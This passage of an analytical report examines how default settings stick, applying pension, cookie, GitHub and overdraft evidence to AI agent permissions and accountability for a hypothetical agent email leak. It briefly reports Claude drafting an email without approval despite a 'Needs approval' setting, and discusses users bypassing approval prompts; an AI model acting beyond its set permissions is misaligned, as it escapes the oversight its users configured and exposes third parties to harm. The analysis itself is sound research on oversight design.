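| Preferences | People have no firm view | People know what they want, and it isn't the default | Jachimowicz and colleagues' proposed explanation for the difference between consumer and environmental choices |
| Difficulty | Finding a better option takes expertise | The better option is obvious | Madrian and Shea's savers, who moved only slowly to other rates and funds |
| Time | People decide quickly | People have time to think | White and colleagues' experiments |
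| Trust | People think that whoever set the default has their interests at heart | People suspect a different motive | Research cited by Jachimowicz and colleagues |
| Reminders | The setting works unnoticed | Its cost keeps coming to people's attention | Refusals of automatic pension increases |
| Cost of leaving | Changing the setting is laborious or means losing a benefit | One click changes it at no cost | Plausible, but seldom varied in experiments |

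In four experiments and a meta-analysis that added four pilot studies, White and colleagues found that defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. A head of support who builds an agent between two meetings is therefore probably more influenced by defaults than an IT manager who spends a week reviewing the same settings.

At the company Madrian and Shea studied, experience and the amount of money at stake also seemed to affect whether people kept the defaults. Among employees earning under $20,000 a year, 74% had both the default contribution rate and the default fund, compared with 30% of those earning between $70,000 and $79,000. The better-paid employees had more to gain from choosing well and probably knew more about investing. Defaults may therefore have the most influence on people who are least able to judge them.

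People may be more likely to keep one default than its opposite. An agent that asks before sending each email repeatedly reminds people of the setting, which gives a busy team a reason to change it. An agent that sends emails without asking gives no such reminder, and if it sends a bad one, the customer may be the only person to notice. The platform's interests can add to this difference, because research on privacy settings has found that a firm can push people to leave a default it dislikes.

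A broad initial retrieval scope meets most of the conditions for a strong default. Few makers have a firm view on which folders an agent should search, checking a drive's permissions takes expertise, and a search that includes the former customer's letter doesn't interrupt anyone. If the scope starts narrow, makers may widen it when the agent fails to find something they know is there. They are less likely to widen it for a document they have forgotten, such as the engineers' notice about leaking tanks.

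These conditions can suggest which settings deserve attention, but not what share of makers will keep a default. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite evidence that people who set defaults often misjudge how much influence those defaults will have. A platform could measure that influence by randomly assigning new makers to an act-first default, an ask-first default or an active choice, then comparing their settings after a week and again after several months.

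## What privacy and software settings show

Pension plans are an imperfect guide to agent builders because nearly everyone who helps run a pension plan wants the default to work. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) points out that employers and the companies that manage the plans both tend to gain when more employees save. Companies that set privacy and software defaults often have different interests from the user. A website may earn more from visitors it can track, and a platform may earn more from agents that run without pausing.

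The choices are also technical, and the person making them may be an administrator or a developer. Defaults might influence such people less than they influence a new employee filling in a pension form.

### The same boxes, ticked and unticked

Many websites show a notice asking visitors to accept cookies, small files that let a site and its advertisers recognise a browser. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested these notices in three experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German-language shopping website. Visitors learned about the study only after they had responded to the notice or 30 seconds had passed.

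In one experiment, the notice listed categories of cookies, such as analytics, social media and marketing, each with a box. Some visitors saw every box already ticked, while others saw only the box for necessary cookies ticked, and nobody could untick that one. To compare the results with a larger sample, Utz and colleagues obtained records from Cookiebot, which supplies consent notices to other websites.

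| Visitors who accepted or refused everything | Optional boxes empty | All boxes ticked |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping website: number of visitors | 1,239 | 1,380 |
| Shopping website: accepted everything | 0.16% | 83.55% |
| Cookiebot: number of decisions | 1,135,090 | 1,988,681 |
| Cookiebot: accepted everything | 5.59% | 98.84% |

The 0.16% on the shopping website was two people. Each website in the Cookiebot data chose its own version of the notice, so those figures don't come from an experiment, but they cover about 2,000 websites and show an even wider gap.

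These percentages leave out everyone who ignored the notice. About 4,000 people saw each version on the shopping website. Just under three in ten of everyone shown the ticked boxes accepted everything, and almost nobody shown the empty boxes did. This difference is close to the average of 27 points that Jachimowicz and colleagues found for yes-or-no choices.

When visitors ignore a cookie notice, a second default determines whether the website tracks them. Many websites at the time tracked visitors unless they objected, but some respondents to Utz and colleagues' follow-up survey assumed that ignoring the notice meant no cookies. An agent builder has a similar second default, which determines what happens when nobody answers a permission prompt.

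The position of the notice affects how many people respond at all. In another of the experiments, 37.1% of visitors interacted with a notice in the bottom left corner, compared with 2.9% for a bar across the top. A website that treats silence as agreement therefore gains from a notice that people overlook.

The visitors' actual preferences are less clear. Almost nobody ticked the boxes when they started empty, but when the notice had two equally prominent buttons, "Accept" and "Decline", more people accepted than declined. Utz and colleagues suggest that people who are fairly relaxed about cookies won't make an effort to enable them, or that a list of what the website does with data makes people trust it less. People making an active choice can therefore answer differently depending on how a product asks the question.

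Some visitors did have firm views. Refusing everything was nearly as common when it took five or six extra clicks as when it took one. The added effort seems to have done little to stop people who already knew they wanted to refuse.

### How companies use the settings they control

Utz and colleagues also examined 1,000 notices from popular European websites, collected in August 2018, soon after the European Union's new data protection law took effect. They found that 57.4% steered visitors towards accepting, for example by highlighting one button or ticking boxes in advance. Another 27.8% had no buttons that could steer anyone. Of the remaining notices, about 80% steered visitors towards accepting. Only 4.2% of all the notices offered a visible choice between accepting and refusing, or between categories.

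*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on the GDPR, reports that in a manual check of notices on 300 news websites, 297 of the sites used dark patterns. These are designs that trick or mislead people into a decision.

Companies can also make people more likely to keep their defaults. In 2010, people who wanted to reject Facebook's privacy defaults faced 50 buttons and 170 options, and Facebook labelled its own settings "recommended". Willis thinks the number of options was meant to encourage people to keep the defaults. The options could also have accumulated as a complicated product grew, but the label did give people a reason to keep Facebook's settings.

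An older example from telephone companies has better numbers. When customers had to ask for a plan that covered repairs to their home wiring, 44% bought it, compared with over 80% when the plan came with the standard package unless they removed it. Google's payments of hundreds of millions of dollars to be the default search engine in web browsers also suggest that companies expect defaults to change what people do.

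Willis contrasts these cases with an experiment in which a default had little or no effect. Participants could opt out easily and at no cost, had to decide during the session, and had no reason to take the default as advice. Much of a default's strength may therefore come from the design around it, which the company usually controls.

### Developers keep defaults too

Research on home wireless routers found that default settings acted as a kind of regulation for poor and poorly educated people. That fits the pension evidence, in which lower-paid employees were more likely to keep the defaults. By the same reasoning, software developers should be among the least likely to keep them.

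GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, provides some evidence about default settings. Its Actions service runs automated jobs called workflows, such as testing new code or publishing a release. Like an agent, a workflow can act unattended with permissions that somebody granted in advance, and it often runs code written by strangers. Each workflow receives a temporary token, a digital key whose permissions determine whether it can only read a project's code or also change it.

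GitHub's workflow token originally allowed both read and write access. In April 2021, GitHub began letting developers limit the permissions of each workflow and letting administrators set a narrower default for a whole organisation, but read and write access remained the initial setting (GitHub, 2021).

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows from 213,854 projects. Only about 900 of them, or 0.2%, set any permissions, and 62% of those, or roughly one in 800 of all the workflows, were limited to read-only access. The paper describes the 99.8% that set no permissions as having more access than they should.

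That figure probably overstates the problem. Koishybayev and colleagues found their projects through activity up to July 2021, when the new control was only a few months old. They selected projects in which a workflow had interacted with GitHub itself, and some of these needed write access. A workflow file also doesn't show whether an administrator had restricted the token elsewhere.

Write access was not technically necessary, however. GitLab's comparable service gave no write access to code by default, and developers who needed it had to set up a key.

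In February 2023, GitHub (2023) called its old default "too permissive" and made read-only access the default for new accounts. In June, GitHub (2023) said that default settings still gave a significant number of workflows full write access they didn't need. It gave no percentage, but the statement is more direct evidence that defaults stick than a count of files, because it separates workflows that use the access from those that merely have it.

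More developers seem to set permissions now. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Abrokwah and Ghaleb, 2025) found that 71.2% of 27,863 workflow files set no permissions, so over a quarter did. The study covered active projects with at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of a "like"), so part of the increase since 2021 may come from the different sample. A file without permissions is also weaker evidence of broad access than it used to be, because newer projects may start with read-only access.

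*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) examined 500 workflows from GitHub's most popular projects and found that 46.3% of the 12,915 jobs had more permission than they needed. The default can't explain all of this, because GitHub gives every step in a job the same permissions, even if only one step needs them.

Giving software more access than it needs can cause damage. In 2026, attackers tampered with software packages that some workflows ran. The packages took the workflows' tokens and used their write permission to save stolen passwords and keys in the victims' projects.

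These studies didn't compare developers with less skilled people, so they show that expertise doesn't eliminate the effect of a default, but not how much it weakens it. Willis expects defaults to have little effect on people who understand their options, such as bank employees choosing their own overdraft coverage. Developers know how to edit a workflow file, but they may not have thought about a particular setting.

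They also get few reminders to do so. A workflow with too little access fails, so its developer probably fixes it soon, but one with too much access shows no problem until somebody misuses it. A maker who gives an agent too wide a retrieval scope is in much the same position.

### Changing a default later

GitHub's 2023 change did not affect existing accounts or projects. New projects in an organisation inherit their initial setting from it, and new organisations in an enterprise account inherit theirs from the enterprise. A project created today can therefore still start with write access because nobody has changed a setting that dates from before 2023.

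By contrast, Anthropic's August 2026 change to Claude Code also moved most existing users who had never saved an approval setting. This may be partly because it loosened a default rather than tightening one. Removing write access from every old workflow would have broken the ones that relied on it, and their owners would have complained. When a company removes permission prompts, existing work keeps running, and any harm comes later and is less visible. Loosening a default for everyone is therefore easier than tightening it, and a company that launches a platform with broad access may have trouble restricting it later.

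### How banks moved customers out of a default

Sometimes a regulator or an administrator sets a default that the company in charge of the product would rather people changed. Willis calls a default slippery if it isn't sticky, or is less sticky than intended. Her main example is US overdraft coverage, in which a bank pays for a purchase that exceeds the customer's balance and charges a fee.

Since 2010, American banks have needed a customer's consent before charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card payments. Without that consent, the bank declines the payment and charges no fee. Regulators cited research on automatic pension enrolment when they chose this default, and hoped especially to protect people who overdrew often.

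The banks had a lot of fee income to lose. In a 2006 sample, a typical debit card overdraft was about $20 and the typical fee was $27. The 14% of customers who overdrew at least five times a year paid over 90% of all overdraft fees. At $27 each, ten overdrafts a year brought in $270 from one customer, enough to cover the cost of quite a few phone calls.

By November 2010, 53% of the customers at one large bank who had overdrawn ten or more times a year had agreed to overdraft coverage, compared with 21% of those who had overdrawn fewer than four times. By 2012, some large banks were signing up more than half of their new customers. Community banks that offered coverage reported an opt-in rate of 60% across all accounts.

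Banks achieved this by turning the usual causes of stickiness around:

- **Effort:** They sent existing customers stamped cards and let them agree at a cash machine. New customers had to tick a box whether they wanted coverage or not, so keeping the default was no easier than leaving it.
- **Endorsement:** Several told customers that most members preferred to have the service.
- **Endowment:** They began asking before the new rule took effect, when customers still had coverage, with slogans such as "Don't lose your ATM and Debit Card Overdraft Protection".

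Some banks kept asking customers to accept overdraft coverage. In a survey by the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group, almost half of those who had agreed to it said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing. Sixty per cent wanted to avoid a fee for declined card payments, but there was no such fee.

### When defaults slip

Willis names four conditions that made the overdraft default slippery. The last column of the table applies them to an administrator who makes ask-first the default for a company's agents.

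| Condition | Pension enrolment | Overdraft coverage | Ask-first agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company opposes the default strongly enough to spend money on it | No | Yes | Possibly, if the platform earns more from uninterrupted work |
| That company can reach people when they decide | No opposing company | Yes | Yes, inside the product |
| People find the choice confusing | Yes | Yes | Often |
| People have weak or conflicting preferences | Yes | Yes | Probably, for many makers |

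Confusion and weak preferences also make people more likely to keep defaults. Someone who doesn't understand the options may keep the default or follow whoever gives advice first. The outcome therefore depends partly on what the company wants and on its access to that person.

Another American rule requires credit card companies to get consent before charging people for going over their credit limit. This resembles the overdraft default, but separate rules limit the size and number of these fees. Most card companies decided that persuading customers to agree was no longer worth the cost.

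Expertise can help people leave a default when they have something to gain. In most American states, shareholders can by default claim damages from directors who fail to take proper care. Directors draft changes to a company's founding documents and control when shareholders vote on them. At 99 of the 100 largest companies, directors had obtained a waiver of the shareholders' right to these damages. GitHub's developers could also change their default, but had no comparable reward for doing so.

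Some companies can defeat a default without persuading users to change it. When Microsoft announced that its browser would ask websites not to track people by default, companies that track web users said they would ignore the request. In *Why Not Privacy by Default?*, Willis applies the argument about slippery defaults to tracking more generally, and notes that most people oppose tracking but want many of the benefits it can provide.

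### Objections to Willis's account

Many people did keep the overdraft default. At a sample of large banks studied by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, customers had changed it on only 15% of all accounts by the end of 2010. Most customers rarely overdraw, though, so keeping the default made little difference to them. Among the heaviest overdrafters at those banks, whom the rule was especially meant to help, 45% had changed it.

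Some of those people may have made a good choice. Coverage can be worth $27 to someone who needs petrol to get to work, and frequent overdrafters have the most use for it. Willis accepts that the banks' methods don't show whether a particular customer was better off. But in a 2012 survey, over 75% of people who had recently overdrawn said they would rather have a card payment declined than pay a $35 fee. In the same year, more than half of those who reported paying a fee on a cash withdrawal or one-off card payment didn't believe they had ever agreed to coverage.

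Another possible reply is that the regulators wrote weak rules. They let banks force new customers to choose, so these customers had no real default. Willis agrees this was a mistake, but points out that existing customers who didn't bank online could keep the default by doing nothing, and many frequent overdrafters in that group probably left it anyway. Stricter rules on marketing and consent might work better, though Willis argues they would restrict companies and customers so much that the default would no longer be a light form of regulation.

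The effort of opting out of a default may also be the wrong thing to focus on. In *Rethinking Nudge*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020) describe it as the main concern of earlier work on designing defaults, and propose a theory based on the effort of getting information. Changing a setting in an agent builder may take one click, but finding out which files an agent could then open may take a day.

The cookie experiment shows that people can be very unlikely to change a protective default when the company doesn't work against it. Utz and colleagues controlled the notices, and the shopping website didn't keep asking people who had refused. Elsewhere, websites that wanted consent could tick the boxes in advance, and nearly two-thirds of the decisions in Cookiebot's data came from notices with every box ticked.

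### Which way an agent's defaults may slip

A platform that chooses its own defaults has no need to make them easy to leave. It can start with the setting it prefers, and inattentive makers will keep it. The risk that Willis describes arises when an administrator or a regulator chooses a more cautious setting but the platform still designs the screens where people decide whether to keep it.

It is especially easy to move people out of an ask-first default, because every permission prompt can offer a way to turn it off. Shortcuts such as Copilot's "always allow" button save people time, so they aren't evidence of a campaign like the banks'. But whatever the reason for a shortcut, offering it when people are most annoyed can move them out of the default. Broad retrieval has no comparable prompt, and a platform may benefit from the fuller answers, so fewer people will probably leave that default.

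Caution can also serve a platform's own interests. GitHub tightened its default even though this made no one's workflow faster, presumably because attacks on its customers' projects hurt GitHub too. A platform has less reason to prevent harm to third parties, who may never learn of it and so never complain.

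## How far people keep the defaults in agent products

Claude Code provides the best public evidence on whether people keep an agent's defaults, because until August 2026 its default was to ask them to approve most of its actions. Anthropic published figures in February and August 2026 on how people responded.

These figures describe people who run an agent for themselves. A developer who switches off the prompts mostly puts their own work at risk. But colleagues will run the agent that the coffee company's head of support makes, and customers will receive its emails. Much less public data exists on makers like her.

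Not every Claude Code user is a developer, though. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Among sessions with some clue to the person's occupation, software-related jobs were the largest group, followed by business and finance. Writing and data analysis grew from about 10% of sessions to 20% over those months. Claude Code's users may therefore be becoming more like the people who build office agents.

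### How people left ask-first

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how often people let Claude Code run without any manual approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as a sign of growing trust, but adds that some of it may come from people who had always wanted Claude to work more independently and were learning to change the settings.

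Selection may also explain some of it. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than others to drop the prompts from the start. Following the same people from their first session would show how much they changed.

The rise is also slower than it would be if every session wore people down equally. If 20% of people had left ask-first after 50 sessions, and the rest had kept leaving at the same rate, about 96% would have left by 750 sessions. This is only a rough guide, because it treats shares of sessions as shares of people. It looks as if some people leave almost at once, while many others keep approving actions for hundreds of sessions. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the early departures. The people who left early probably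 knew what they wanted or had taken someone's advice.

Experienced users, who approved fewer steps, also interrupted Claude more often. They stopped it in around 9% of turns (a turn is a stretch of work between one instruction and the next), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening.

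Interrupting an agent is also a different kind of control from refusing an action. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions mostly help get the work right rather than prevent harm. They also suit programming, where people can test code before they release it, but achieve much less once the support agent has emailed a customer.

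### What was in their settings

In August, Anthropic published figures from June 2026 that show several ways of avoiding prompts:

| What people had done | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Created an allow-rule, which lets matching shell commands run without a prompt | 49.5% | Active command-line users |
| Bypassed permissions, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | Users |
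| Started with permission checks bypassed | 25% | Interactive sessions |

The 62% includes anyone who had ever clicked "don't ask again", even just once for a harmless command, so it overstates how many people had given up on ask-first. The 25% is firmer evidence, because those sessions began with no permission checks. However, it is a share of sessions rather than people, and a few heavy users can account for many sessions.

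These people left the default against the platform's advice. Anthropic named the command-line option for skipping all prompts "dangerously-skip-permissions" and called its use unsafe in most situations. In Willis's overdraft example, by contrast, customers left the default after banks spent money persuading them to.

Allow-rules can be less restrictive than they sound. Anthropic reported that 5% allowed any shell command, and that another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run with any input. The two permissions are nearly equivalent, since a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. It is unclear which users these percentages cover. If they cover all active command-line users, almost everyone who had written a rule had effectively removed the check on shell commands. If they cover only users with a rule, slightly under half of those users had done so, or about 24% of all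 active command-line users.

The share of people with an allow-rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. A platform that looked only at new users' first month would therefore have overestimated how many people keep the default.

UpGuard (2026), a security company, examined the rules in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. In 22.2% of them, a rule let the agent delete files without asking. In 19.7%, the agent could upload code to a shared project, and in 14.5% it could run any Python script.

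Some of this breadth probably came from Claude Code's suggestions. After someone has approved similar actions several times, the program offers to add a rule, and UpGuard found that the suggested rule could cover a command with any arguments. Someone tired of approving downloads from one website might agree to allow downloads from every website. The suggested rule acts as a second default, setting how much more a person allows when they change the first.

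Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule forbidding anything. This fits the idea that people choose from the options a prompt shows them. According to Anthropic's documentation, a prompt in Manual mode lets the user approve an action once or allow it from then on, while someone who wants a permanent ban has to think of it independently. But a ban is also less necessary when the agent will ask anyway, so the rarity of bans is weaker evidence for this idea than it looks.

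The developers in UpGuard's sample may also have been less careful than average, because they published files that developers usually keep out of public projects. A developer who never granted a lasting permission may not have had such a file at all, so the sample can show what people allowed once they began making exceptions, but not how many people made none.

### Why ask-first may slip when act-first doesn't

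Permission prompts keep reminding people of an ask-first default and offer a way to turn it off, while act-first and broad-retrieval defaults give no such reminders. If this difference matters, people will probably tend to switch away from ask-first even when no company is trying to undermine it, and to keep act-first and broad retrieval even when many of them would not have chosen those settings.

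The number of reminders may matter more than how persuasive each one is. Let *q* be the chance that someone leaves a default on any one occasion that brings it to mind, and *n* the number of such occasions. The share who still have the default is then

(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A typical session that Anthropic studied contained about four instructions, and each instruction led to about ten actions on average. If one action in ten needed approval, a person with 750 sessions would have seen about 3,000 prompts. Even if each prompt had only about a one in 6,000 chance of making someone leave, 40% of people would have left by then.

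The maker of an act-first support agent might hear about it four times a year, when a customer complains. Even if each complaint had a one in ten chance of persuading her to change the setting, about 66% of makers would still have it after a year. Each complaint would have to be about 600 times as persuasive as a prompt for complaints to have roughly the same overall effect as prompts. The formula assumes that all people and all prompts are alike, which the February figures contradict, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict a real share.

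Reminders also affect which way people change a setting, since a needless prompt is a reason to loosen it and a bad email is a reason to tighten it. Model review also reminds people of the setting when it blocks an action. At Gusto, which uses Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewing model blocked something in about 10% of sessions. An engineer who thinks a block was mistaken has more reason to turn off the checks than to go back to approving everything by hand.

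The figures from Claude Code are consistent with this explanation. But people may have switched away from ask-first because it didn't suit them, and might have switched away from an unsuitable act-first default just as readily. Anthropic's data can't separate the two possibilities because they cover only people who started with ask-first.

Randomly assigning new makers to an ask-first default, an act-first default or an active choice could test whether they leave ask-first more readily than their preferences explain, and act-first less readily. Suppose 30% of those with an active choice pick act-first and keep it. If preferences explain everything, about 30% of the ask-first group should leave their default, and about 70% of the act-first group should leave theirs. If 50% left ask-first and only 20% left act-first, that would strongly support the asymmetry. Results close to 30% and 70% would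 refute it.

Smaller tests could look for the reasons makers keep or change each default. If makers leave ask-first because the prompt has a button that stops future prompts, they should keep it longer when the platform moves that button to the settings page. If they keep act-first because they don't see what the agent does, a weekly summary of everything it sent should lead more of them to change the setting. If makers who get 50 prompts a day leave ask-first no sooner than those who get two, the effort of answering is probably not the cause.

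Anthropic's change of default in August 2026 was close to such a test. Anthropic kept Manual available through a keyboard shortcut, so if quiet defaults stick, few people should have switched back. Anthropic's announcement, updated in October, doesn't include a count of those who did, and no other public count seems to exist.

A low count of people who leave auto mode would be hard to interpret by itself. People might stay because they haven't noticed the setting, or because it suits them better than being asked for approval or having no checks. The count would also need to separate people who switch to Manual for one risky job from those who save it as their normal setting.

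The timing of the change allows a better comparison. For about six weeks, people on individual and Team plans had the new default while Enterprise and API customers still had the old one, so Anthropic could compare how approval settings changed in the two groups. Large companies differ from individual subscribers in many ways, but Anthropic could account for the gap that existed before August.

### Makers of agents for other people

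The largest public dataset on makers is old. In November 2023 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT subscribers build and share custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs. In *GPTs Window Shopping*, Zhao, Ikram and Kaafar (2024) analysed the public records of 334,348 GPTs, the newest from January 2024. Makers could give a GPT web browsing, image generation and data analysis, which let it run Python code. They could also add "actions", which connected it to outside services.

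The shares below come from dividing Zhao and colleagues' counts for each category by its total.

| Category of GPT | Number | Browsing on | Image generation on | Data analysis on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All GPTs | 334,348 | 94% | 87% | 49% |
| Programming | 8,288 | 94% | 74% | 69% |
| Research | 12,159 | 94% | 80% | 49% |
| Writing | 9,813 | 91% | 84% | 33% |
| Image-making | 4,639 | 83% | 98% | 31% |

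More programming GPTs had image generation than had data analysis, the tool that runs code, which is strange if makers picked the tools they needed. It would make sense if image generation was on by default, data analysis was off, and many makers changed neither. Makers did adjust the settings to some extent, since programming GPTs had data analysis more often than other GPTs and image generation less often. But we can't tell from the final settings how many people kept a default without knowing what the defaults were.

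An unused drawing tool does little harm, so leaving it on is also weak evidence of how makers treat a setting that lets an agent send emails. Actions, the closest equivalent to connecting the support agent to a mailbox, appeared in only 2.96% of GPTs. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the skill and resources needed to set them up. Many of the GPTs may have been little more than experiments, because only 28.5% had more than ten conversations.

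Makers of popular agents might be more selective. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) found image generation in 63.2% of the top GPTs that used built-in tools, compared with the 87% among all GPTs. However, that study identified tools from the GPTs' instructions, so it could have missed image generation that makers left on without mentioning, and they probably wouldn't mention a default they had forgotten.

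Anthropic's February study has more recent data on agents that developers built on its API. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Claude classified the calls and tended to report human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats such estimates as upper bounds. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and some agents were probably being tested rather than doing real work.

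Human involvement also fell as the work got harder, from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. This resembles the drift away from approvals in Claude Code, although the study couldn't follow individual developers or show whether they chose a safeguard, kept one that came with the product or copied one from elsewhere.

How often developers copy defaults from sample code deserves its own study. OpenAI's sample code for connecting to outside tools turns approval off, and a search of public projects could count how many developers kept that line after changing the server address. The studies cited in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) suggest that research on published configurations has so far concentrated on coding tools. That paper compares security rules in Claude Code's instruction files with the tool's built-in controls, using only text from public projects and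 running no agents. The same method would work for OpenAI's sample, but it would miss companies' private agents, which probably include most support agents.

### Defaults that the documentation leaves out

Researchers can measure whether people keep a default only if they know what the default is. In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues audited the documentation of 30 AI assistants and agent-building platforms from 18 companies. They listed 788 settings and actions that let people limit what a product did or how it used their data. Only 40% had a documented default state. The share was 19% for opt-outs that required sending the company a request.

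Some of these controls matter a good deal for agents. Of the 28 products where the question applied, 19 could require approval before the agent acted, and 21 could limit which apps, sites, files or networks it could reach. A maker who knows that such a control exists still doesn't know from that alone whether she has to do anything about it.

The head of support might read that her agent builder can require approval for emails and assume that it already does. If she opens the settings page and finds approval switched off, she can't tell whether that is the platform's default or the IT manager changed it. She would also have to create a new agent to find out whether a colleague's next one will start with approval on or off. She may keep the setting without really agreeing to it.

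The gap is awkward for administrators too. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists six questions for organisations to settle, starting with which permission mode is the default for each group and who may change it. If the platform doesn't document its default, organisations have to find it by testing, and test again whenever the platform updates its product.

Kochar and colleagues also built a small AI travel agent to show what can happen when defaults are treated as consent. It had six possible actions, including buying a non-refundable ticket, sending passport details to an airline and signing the user up for a newsletter. When the platform's defaults counted as the user's consent, four of the six ran without approval. Otherwise, the agent had to ask before doing anything the user had not explicitly allowed. The defaults were invented for the demonstration, so four out of six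 is not an estimate for real products.

The 40% figure probably understates somewhat how well defaults are documented. The 788 controls include 73 for deleting data and 34 for making requests under privacy law, and it is hard to say what default a delete button would have. Even if none of those 107 had a documented default, leaving them out would raise the share only to about 46%. The figure also counts controls rather than products, so Databricks' agent platform, with 51 controls, affects it more than DeepSeek, with nine. Many of the controls concern advertising or AI training rather than what an agent may do.

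Kochar and colleagues worked from the United States and may not have seen settings that companies offer elsewhere, or documentation available only to paying customers. They used an AI model to find the pages and checked each one themselves, but the search may have missed some.

Michael and Roesner's audit also covers what companies write about their products, which may differ from what the products do. Claude drafted an email without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval", and they found the request labelled as not requiring approval in their browser's technical log. ChatGPT refused an email task and cited OpenAI's safety checks, so it appeared to have a hidden check that made it stricter than its settings.

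## Who is accountable for what a default does

Suppose the head of support asks the coffee company's agent to send a spreadsheet of open warranty claims to the firm that repairs its machines. The spreadsheet holds the names, addresses and phone numbers of 2,000 customers. The agent picks a mailing list with a similar name and sends the spreadsheet to 300 shops that sell the machines. No permission prompt appears, because the agent is set to act-first.

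### Four meanings of "accountable"

Someone who asks who is accountable for the leak may want to know who caused it, who had a duty to prevent it, who owes an explanation, or who should pay for the harm, and the answers can differ.

Several people helped cause the leak. The head of support gave a vague instruction, a colleague had given two mailing lists almost the same name, and somebody at the platform made act-first the default. The colleague did nothing wrong, so causing a harm isn't enough to make someone responsible for it. The people with a duty to prevent the leak were those who should have taken some step against it, such as an IT manager whose job included checking new agents. Someone who owes an explanation has to give reasons for a decision, and may owe nothing more if the reasons are good. Someone who did nothing wrong may still have to pay, as when an employer pays for an employee's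 mistake.

Explanations depend on records. Kochar and colleagues point out that when one agent hands work to others, people may know only the agent they spoke to, and the agents further along may not know whom they are working for. For a default, the record must also show whether anyone chose the setting. OpenAI gives customers on its larger plans a log of every change to every workspace agent and a trace of every run. An investigator could use these records to find out whether the head of support had changed the approval rule, but not why OpenAI chose the starting value.

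It is hard to show that the platform's default caused a leak, because it did so only if the maker would not have picked act-first herself and the person asked to approve the email would have refused. On the hypothetical platform where 95% of makers keep act-first and 30% would have picked it anyway, 65 of every 95 act-first agents, or 68%, have that setting because of the default. If people refuse 13.6% of bad actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the default caused about 9% of such leaks (0.68 × 0.136). If they refuse 59.6%, as in Yan's experiment, it caused about 41%.

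Out of 1,000 leaks like this one, the default would then have caused between 90 and 410. Yet any single email would more likely than not have gone out anyway. A court that asked each victim to prove otherwise, with no further evidence about the maker, would reject all 1,000 claims against the platform. So a platform's duty to choose its defaults carefully makes more sense as a duty about all its agents together than as one about any single email.

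### The argument that the platform is responsible

The argument has three premises: the platform chose the default, it could foresee that many makers would keep it, and it could easily have chosen a different one. If all three are true, the platform shares responsibility for the harm that follows when makers keep the default.

The platform can hardly deny that it chose the default. It might argue that some value has to apply when nobody picks one, but it could have made every maker choose, and even where a default is unavoidable, somebody decides what it is. The platform can more plausibly deny choosing when another company set the value, as when a plugin's developer decides whether Microsoft 365 Copilot's users can silence a prompt.

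Research on nudges leaves considerable doubt about how many people keep a given default, but a platform can count how many of the people building agents on it do. Even if it was guessing at launch, it should know a year later. It is less likely to know how much harm the default does, because third parties who are harmed seldom know whom to tell.

The premise about cost is the weakest. A platform can change a starting value with very little work, but ask-first takes up its customers' time. In the earlier calculation with a harm of $500 per mistake, having typical testers approve everything cost almost as much as acting first. A platform could honestly use figures like these to defend act-first.

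But instead of asking about everything, a builder could ask only before an agent sends an attachment to more than 20 people outside the company. Few emails would trigger that prompt, but this one would have. Sometimes a platform's own advice shows that a safer setting was feasible. HiveMQ, for example, recommends refusing controlled actions that nobody has approved, but ships the opposite setting. There may be a technical reason, but a company that doesn't ship the setting it recommends ought to be able to explain why.

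### Replies on the platform's behalf

A platform can fairly say that makers are competent adults doing their jobs if those makers are a bank's security team. It is less fair to say so when the platform advertises its builder to people who have never written code, because someone can be very good at customer support without knowing what an approval setting does. Even the developers on GitHub left workflows with access they didn't need.

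The platform can also say that the maker could have changed the setting. This assumes she knew that the setting existed and what its value was, but products often don't document this. The platform also can't use this argument against the 2,000 customers, who couldn't change anything. At most, it affects how the platform and the coffee company divide the cost.

The same is true of the reply that the company accepted the platform's terms. Businesses can reasonably agree on who carries a risk, and a customer may get a lower price for carrying it. But accepting a long contract isn't evidence that anyone thought about a particular setting, and the people on the spreadsheet never signed it.

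The strongest reply is that makers know their own use. The platform can't tell whether an agent will send order confirmations or medical results, while the head of support knows what is in the spreadsheet. She therefore has a duty that nobody at the platform could carry out for her. But the platform can know how often agents pick the wrong recipient across millions of emails, and she can't weigh that risk against her own use unless the platform tells her. Her knowledge is a reason for the two to share responsibility and for the platform to explain its defaults.

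### The same leak with four histories

Each party's share of responsibility depends on how the agent came to send the spreadsheet without asking. In every version below, the coffee company should be the first to answer to its customers, because they gave their details to the company and have probably never heard of the platform. The last column shows who should bear the cost once the businesses have settled up with each other. These are moral judgements, and the law divides responsibility differently.

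| What happened | Who should have prevented the leak | Who owes an explanation of the setting | Who should finally bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
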